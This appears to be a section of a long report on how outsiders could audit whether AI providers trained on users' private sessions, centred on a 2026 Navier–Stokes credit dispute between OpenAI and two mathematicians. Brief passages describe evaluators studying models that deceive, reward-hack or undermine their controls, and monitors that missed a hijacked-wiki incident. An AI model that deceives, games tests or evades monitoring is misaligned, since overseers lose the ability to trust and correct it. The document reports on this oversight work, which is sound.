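A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one small fine-tuning step on a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would therefore take roughly 34 to 69 hours on one chip. This is practical for a small fine-tuning run but not for the whole training of a leading model.

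Proving something about the finished model takes less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the provider first commits to its weights, then the auditor chooses texts, and the provider proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main parts of this proof took 131 seconds. Such proofs could supply the probabilities the mathematician needs to rank her canary, although testing 1,000 names separately would take about 36 hours. They do not show which data the provider used.

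None of these methods connects a training record to the person it came from. A provider could turn a user's lemma into a Lean task, drop her identifier, sign the dataset honestly and pass every test, and no record would match the fingerprint of her draft. To trace the task back to her, the signed records would have to start when a session leaves the product logs and cover every later conversion. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes tying proofs of fine-tuning to the origin of the data and the rules for using it, which is the right idea if the stated origin is true.

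### Who could do this now

The provider could do most of the tracing if it kept good lineage records. An outsider needs the provider's cooperation or legal power over it. No outsider appears to have published an audit that follows one user's session into training.

| Route | Who starts it | Could it reach her session? |
|---|---|---|
| Security or management certificate | The provider | Only by chance, if the auditor's sample includes it |
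| Privacy regulator | The regulator, often after a complaint | Yes |
| Lawsuit | The user | Yes, if a judge orders it |
| Whistleblower | An employee or contractor | Possibly, if that person worked on the data |
| Embedded evaluators | The provider and the evaluator | Depends on their agreement |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | State law | Probably not |

Certificates are the most common evidence that providers offer business customers. A SOC 2 report covers a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, ISO 27001 covers its management of information security, and ISO 42001 covers its management of AI. An auditor might check that the provider has a procedure for opt-outs and that staff followed it in a sample of cases. Such checks make careless mistakes less likely, but even an accurate certificate doesn't rule out that a session ended up in the wrong training batch.

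Privacy regulators in the EU have much stronger powers. Under the GDPR, they can demand information, obtain all the personal data a company holds and inspect its equipment. But they have few engineers and many complaints, so they are unlikely to open a full investigation over a single lemma, though a pattern of similar complaints might lead to one.

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later that year to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. The newspaper's side also searched OpenAI's training data on machines that the company provided. An individual would struggle to pay for a case like that, and many consumer terms require arbitration, where she could usually demand fewer documents.

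Whistleblowers can reveal a process that no outsider knew to ask about, as the leaked documents on Project Lily did. But whistleblowers rarely have a complete record of it. For example, a contractor who converts sessions into tasks may never see which users the sessions came from.

### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its assessments of risk. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

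Two of the evaluators have described their tasks at OpenAI in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

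The evaluators' stated purposes concern how models behave, and they don't settle whether an evaluator may also examine how the company uses private sessions. Anyone who wants to rely on the evaluators for this should ask them whether their written scope includes it. Apollo is studying whether training encourages models to undermine controls, so it could plausibly come across tasks made from users' sessions. To trace such a task back to a user, it would also need the session logs and the settings history.

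Evaluators who get access may not be able to publish everything they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

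OpenAI's scheme has drawn more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same level of access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the agreements don't meet that promise. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An audit to check whether a provider trained on private sessions would need such broad access, because a provider that chooses which datasets to show can leave out the one containing those sessions.

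### What the Illinois audits will cover

Illinois passed the first state law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will need a yearly compliance audit from January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* states that the auditors will examine the models' risks and the measures against them. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

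On that description, an auditor would check whether a company followed its safety framework. Training on a private proof does not obviously violate such a framework, so the auditor would probably not look for it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a user could not sue under it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The law also protects employees who raise AI safety concerns and requires confidential channels for reporting them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A report that the company trained on customers' code against their wishes might count as a privacy concern rather than a safety concern, so an employee should get legal advice before relying on that protection.

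### The providers' objections

Providers have good reasons to resist an open inspection. Their datasets and methods are trade secrets, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* predicts that developers will hesitate to reveal training records. The logs also contain millions of other people's conversations, so an auditor who reads them to protect one user's privacy would violate the privacy of others. Searching the records is also expensive, especially if the provider never kept lineage records.

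One answer is to let an independent auditor search the records without taking any data away. The mathematician gives her draft to the auditor, who runs an agreed search program inside the provider's systems and reports only whether it found the draft. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for their proofs, in which the provider discloses only hashes and the full data stays on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

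A cryptographic audit would not require anyone to trust the auditor with the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function they choose. For example, a function could return "yes" if a record resembles the mathematician's draft closely enough, and the auditor would see only that result. Proving the training takes so much computation that, for a large model, an auditor in a locked room is more realistic.

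If the program wrongly matches one task in 10,000, a search of 80,000 tasks will produce about eight false matches, and nearly everyone who asks will get a "yes". A specialist therefore has to read the matches before the auditor answers. People could also misuse the service to find out whether a rival has discussed an idea with the assistant, so the service should accept only texts that match the asker's own sessions and limit how many each person can submit.

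The auditor should also be able to answer "cannot tell". Otherwise a provider whose software deletes every identifier would get a "no" whenever the search failed, and would look better than one that kept proper records.

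## The Navier–Stokes dispute: the checks applied to one case

In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician and professor at New York University, asked OpenAI whether a new model had trained on his and Levent Alpöge's Codex sessions. Such an audit would answer that question. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had put the unpublished drafts of a joint project into Codex. OpenAI had then used the new model, which was its own, to solve a more famous problem in the same field.

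### From the drafts to OpenAI's proof

The project concerned the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which describe how fluids move. The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion, and the Euler equations leave it out. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth three-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow can blow up, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians widely see blowup in the Euler equations as a step towards an answer.

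Buckmaster and Alpöge worked together in a personal capacity for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised Buckmaster's public statement on his blog, dates their breakthrough to August 15. They extended a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. They used the extended method to prove that solutions to three fluid equations, including Euler, can blow up even if the force is smooth, and they checked the arguments in Lean.

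They had not solved Navier–Stokes. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a note signed "a worried Belgian researcher", adds that they believed they had a result for a version with weaker viscosity but had not finished checking it or writing it up.

OpenAI gives the dates of its own work, which the table combines with the pair's.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge have their breakthrough |
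| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| September 5 | The model's agents find a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and talks to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, with Buckmaster's statement |
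| September 8 | OpenAI announces its solution |

OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can blow up. OpenAI also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of them in about 50 hours by proving that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force.

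OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model when one became available. The group that found the proof, which had about 10,000 agents, showed that a fluid initially at rest can blow up under a smooth force, which the official problem statement allows. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

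Buckmaster also says that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck twice asked him to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck replied that he was referring only to a possible rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

### What each side says about the data

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he says, got no answer. *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), eChai Ventures' collection of the public posts, quotes him as writing, "I do not know whether our data was used." He also wrote that he was not accusing anyone.

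In its announcement, OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. The company says their de-identified data is unlikely to have helped through training, but that it "cannot rule out" such help. Alpöge credited OpenAI with "straight coming clean", but the statement is not quite an admission. OpenAI might not know whether the sessions entered training, or it might know that they did and be unsure whether they improved the model. Its training records could show whether the sessions were used, but not whether they improved the model.

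Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has described using feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex "in a holistic way". OpenAI's terms describe the same general practice, so his remark doesn't show whether these two users' drafts were among the data used.

Buckmaster took a harder line after reading OpenAI's announcement, writing on Mastodon that the company was openly admitting to using training data from after the pair had found their result. But OpenAI had said only that it began training the model on August 28, and a model can train in September on data from the spring. By October, The Week's *Proof* (2026) was quoting a New York Times column in which the mathematicians said that OpenAI's proof had "ripped off their unpublished work". This claim is much stronger than Buckmaster's original statement, and supporting it would require evidence about the training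 data that nobody has made public.

### The account and its settings

OpenAI trains on Codex sessions by default if the user has a personal plan, but not if the sessions come through a business workspace or the API. According to TNW, it is still not known which products and plans the pair used. Buckmaster paid for the tools from his research funds, but a research grant can pay for a personal plan, a business workspace or API access.

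An investigator would also need to know whether either man had switched training off, whether they had allowed training on full Codex environments, and whether they had ever clicked a feedback button. They may also have used more than one account, each with its own terms.

OpenAI's caveat is a small clue to whether the sessions were open to training. If every session had come from an account with training off, the company could have said so, which would have been a far better answer than "unlikely". It could have checked the plans and settings without reading any drafts. So either some of the sessions were open to training, OpenAI had not finished checking the accounts when it published, or it did not fully trust its own controls. Buckmaster and Alpöge could narrow down these possibilities by publishing dated records of their plans and settings.

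If they had left a personal account on its default setting, OpenAI's terms allowed the company to train on their prompts. Their complaint would then be that it is unfair for a business to use its customers' unpublished work to compete with them.

### Whether there was enough time

The pair's breakthrough came 13 days before training started and 21 days before OpenAI's proof. Cursor's live training shows that a provider can turn users' reactions into a new model within hours. Training on a long mathematical draft would probably have taken longer, because OpenAI would have had to select and prepare it first. All of this could have happened within three weeks, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI trains on user data that quickly.

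The newer version of the model makes it harder to set a latest possible date, because OpenAI doesn't say when it switched the agents over. If the new version arrived on September 3, for example, its training could have included data that wasn't used for the September 1 version. An investigator would therefore need the data cut-off for every checkpoint the agents used.

The timing objection is much weaker for the earlier sessions. The project had been going for almost a year, so a draft from the spring could have been used to train an older OpenAI model, and the new model could have learned from the older model's output. Such a draft might contain the choice of method, the obstacles and the failed attempts, which could help a model working on the same problem, but it would not contain the August breakthrough.

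Given these dates, OpenAI's model is fairly unlikely to have learned the pair's finished proof from their sessions, but there was plenty of time for it to have learned from their earlier work.

### What the similar proofs show

OpenAI says the proofs "differ significantly". Its Euler result does differ, because the pair's proof uses an outside force and OpenAI's doesn't. Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means.

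The Navier–Stokes proof is closer to Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. According to eChai Ventures, Bubeck accepted at the same briefing that it follows a similar method. OpenAI told Buckmaster about the route before he saw the proof, and he recognised it as the one he and Alpöge had quietly chosen.

However, the method was public. Scientific American credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with developing the approach that OpenAI's system used, and Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge did not invent it, and nor did a language model. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the earlier papers. The official problem has versions with an outside force, and OpenAI assigned these to some of its agents. A model could therefore have arrived at the same general approach without seeing any private draft.

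The mathematician Terence Tao, who had read the pair's papers before publication, also thought the method could probably be extended to Navier–Stokes. He expected enormous technical difficulties but saw no obstacle in principle, and suggested that someone might manage it with enough computing power. His view makes a result like OpenAI's less surprising from someone who already had the Euler proof. It doesn't explain how OpenAI's agents got that far without seeing the pair's version, though the agents' own Euler solution may have helped.

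After starting to read OpenAI's proof, Alpöge wrote that it looked more like "another euler blowup proof we had" than like the work the pair had just published. If that other proof was also in the Codex sessions and shares unusual steps with OpenAI's that are not in the published literature, this would be much better evidence than a shared method. But his post was a first impression, included jokes, and did not list any matching steps.

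He and Buckmaster could test the idea by giving their dated drafts to a few specialists in fluid equations who have no connection to either company. The specialists would look for shared choices that the problem doesn't require, such as the same unusual starting guess for the shape of the flow. Lean can't make this comparison. The mathematician Olga Holtz argued, in a post that Torres (2026) quotes in *No. 025*, that checking a proof in Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

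### Looking up the sessions

The pair's work could have helped OpenAI in three main ways. Its staff or agents could have opened the sessions, its model could have been trained on them, or the company could have heard a rumour that a solution was within reach. More than one of these could be true.

OpenAI denies that anyone opened the sessions. Its researcher Noam Brown said that no one at the company read what the pair had typed, and that the model worked on high-security computers with no live connection to the web. TNW points out a reason not to rely entirely on these assurances: Brown also said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on released models, not during internal evaluations, and no monitoring system had caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. OpenAI says it used both monitoring and isolation for the Navier–Stokes effort.

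OpenAI's behaviour after it found the proof also counts against a lookup. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge, which Bubeck has confirmed is genuine, offered the pair "all the academic accolades" for the Navier–Stokes result. Bubeck says he was surprised to learn on the call with Buckmaster that they had solved Euler instead. Someone who had read their drafts would already have known this. The message predates the public quarrel, so it is better evidence than a later denial, but it is weak evidence of what an agent might have read without reporting it.

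### Learning from a rumour

OpenAI accepts the rumour explanation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". Buckmaster agrees that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after it had heard about the pair's work.

A rumour like this can be valuable even if it contains no mathematics. As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs $5 million and the company would pay $50 million for a solution. If the company thinks the chance of success is 2%, the expected return is $1 million, which is less than the cost. If a rumour raises that estimate to 20%, the expected return is $10 million, and the attempt is worth making. Willison compares the situation to computer security, where news that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to send agents to find it.

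The rumour was also wrong in almost every detail. Elliot Glazer, who leads mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace it and learned that the original version said Claude had proved Navier–Stokes and another Millennium problem, the Hodge conjecture, "true". The pair had used several models, had solved neither problem, and had found blowup, not the smoothness the rumour implied. Someone who had read the Codex sessions would probably not have started a rumour with so many errors.

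The rumour's origin is still unclear. Glazer could trace every version only as far as OpenAI employees, none of whom could name an outside source. The post that made it famous, with 3.4 million views, seems to have appeared on Friday, September 4, three days after OpenAI says it started work, so the company probably heard an earlier, more private version. Bubeck says that Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee that Wednesday, which was also after the start date.

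The rumour may have included part of the pair's idea as well as the news that they had succeeded. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had its AI pursue a path based partly on "rumors of a strategy that might work", though he thought it unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's prompts. OpenAI says it gave the agents only versions of the official problem at first, and later their own intermediate results. It also says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it used, which could confirm or contradict this account.

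### Training on the sessions

The rumour explains why OpenAI started on September 1, but not why its model could solve the problem. Many people had tried Navier–Stokes, and knowing that a solution exists does not show how to find it. The model may simply have been good enough. It also solved the unforced Euler problem, which the pair's published work does not cover, and OpenAI reports a large jump in the model's general mathematical ability.

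Training on the sessions could also have contributed. A model trained on lemmas from the pair's drafts might be slightly better at proofs about blowup, including ones the pair never attempted, so the differences between the Euler results don't rule this out. The denial that anyone accessed "specific user data" during the effort doesn't rule it out either, because training would have happened beforehand. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's consumer terms make training on the sessions technically plausible, but that no evidence proves it happened.

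Together, the rumour and the model's general ability are enough to explain the facts made public so far, though training on the sessions remains possible.

| Point | Public status | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The pair put their drafts into Codex | Buckmaster says so, and OpenAI doesn't dispute it | The accounts' session lists |
| A rumour prompted OpenAI's effort | Both sides agree | OpenAI's messages and first prompts, with dates |
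| OpenAI's staff or agents opened the sessions | OpenAI denies it | Access logs for stored sessions, and the agents' own logs |
| OpenAI's terms allowed training on the sessions | Unknown | Plans, settings and feedback clicks on each date |
| The sessions, or tasks made from them, entered training | Unknown | Dataset lists for each checkpoint and for any older models it learned from |
| Training on them helped the model find the proof | Unknown; OpenAI considers it unlikely | Repeated retraining without them, which is probably impractical |

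OpenAI holds nearly all of these records and could let an independent auditor search them. If the auditor found that no session had ever been eligible for training and that the controls had worked, nobody would need to study the weights.

### Andreas Thom's complaint

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, press reports described a similar complaint about an earlier result. On August 1, OpenAI had announced that its Astra model had constructed the first known non-sofic group. Groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate each finite part of it as closely as one likes. Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, recognised the approach as one he had developed with Gábor Kun.

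Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. After the August announcement, he asked two OpenAI researchers, Bubeck and Mark Sellke, whether the model had been trained on those conversations or could access them as it reasoned. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes Sellke's full answer: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

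When OpenAI later said that it couldn't rule out help from Buckmaster and Alpöge's data, Thom concluded that Sellke's answer could have covered only direct access, and called the answer "plainly dishonest". His suspicion is understandable, but the two statements concern different users and different models, so OpenAI's later caution doesn't show that Sellke's answer was false. Sellke may have had someone check, and if so, OpenAI could easily explain what they checked. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on September 10 that OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts.

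Thom switched training off on June 29, about a month before OpenAI announced the result. That suggests his account had allowed training until then. OpenAI's opt-out protects only new conversations, so its terms probably still let it train on the earlier ones. The dates allow more time for training on these discussions than in the Navier–Stokes case, because some may have taken place months before the announcement. An investigator would still need to know when Astra's training ended.

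The similarity between Astra's proof and Thom's work is harder to judge. Thom says he was surprised that Astra used his approach, because others, based on quantum games, had seemed more promising. But he and Kun had published their approach, and a model can try an unfashionable method as easily as a popular one. The most useful comparison would be between Astra's proof and the unpublished extensions in Thom's chats. A step that appears in both, but in none of his papers, would need an explanation. Thom has not claimed to have proof that his chats were used, but he wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

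### How mathematicians have responded

Several mathematicians have asked for better records. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *A Modest Proposal* that the community should demand documentation of the agents, training data, prompts and dates behind OpenAI's result. According to the Belgian note, OpenAI's paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author, which hides where the strategy came from and what the company's researchers contributed. OpenAI could publish the prompts and dates fairly easily. They would show how much it had steered the agents, which Buckmaster says was more than he was first told, but not what the model had been trained on.

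Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration on September 11 against AI companies' race to solve famous problems. They complained that companies often announce solutions too quickly to cite earlier work properly, which raises serious questions about attribution and plagiarism. Their main concern was the effect on mathematics as a whole, so the declaration is not evidence about how any company handles private sessions.

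*Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers at the university criticised the company. It also says that some mathematicians now wonder whether their Codex sessions were used to train new models, and warns that mathematicians will become more secretive if they think a laboratory might spend millions to overtake them. In her New York Times column, Zeynep Tufekci asks why mathematicians would still present early work at conferences.

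So far there is more evidence of worry than of changed habits. The public responses include no count of mathematicians who have stopped using Codex or moved to local models, and no new rule from a major university or mathematical society about which accounts its members should use for unpublished work. Researchers who want to keep using OpenAI's models can apply to its programme for academics, which predates the dispute and under which OpenAI doesn't train on their sessions by default. Joining it would give a mathematician like Buckmaster a clearer promise about future drafts, but he would still be unable to check what happened to the old ones.
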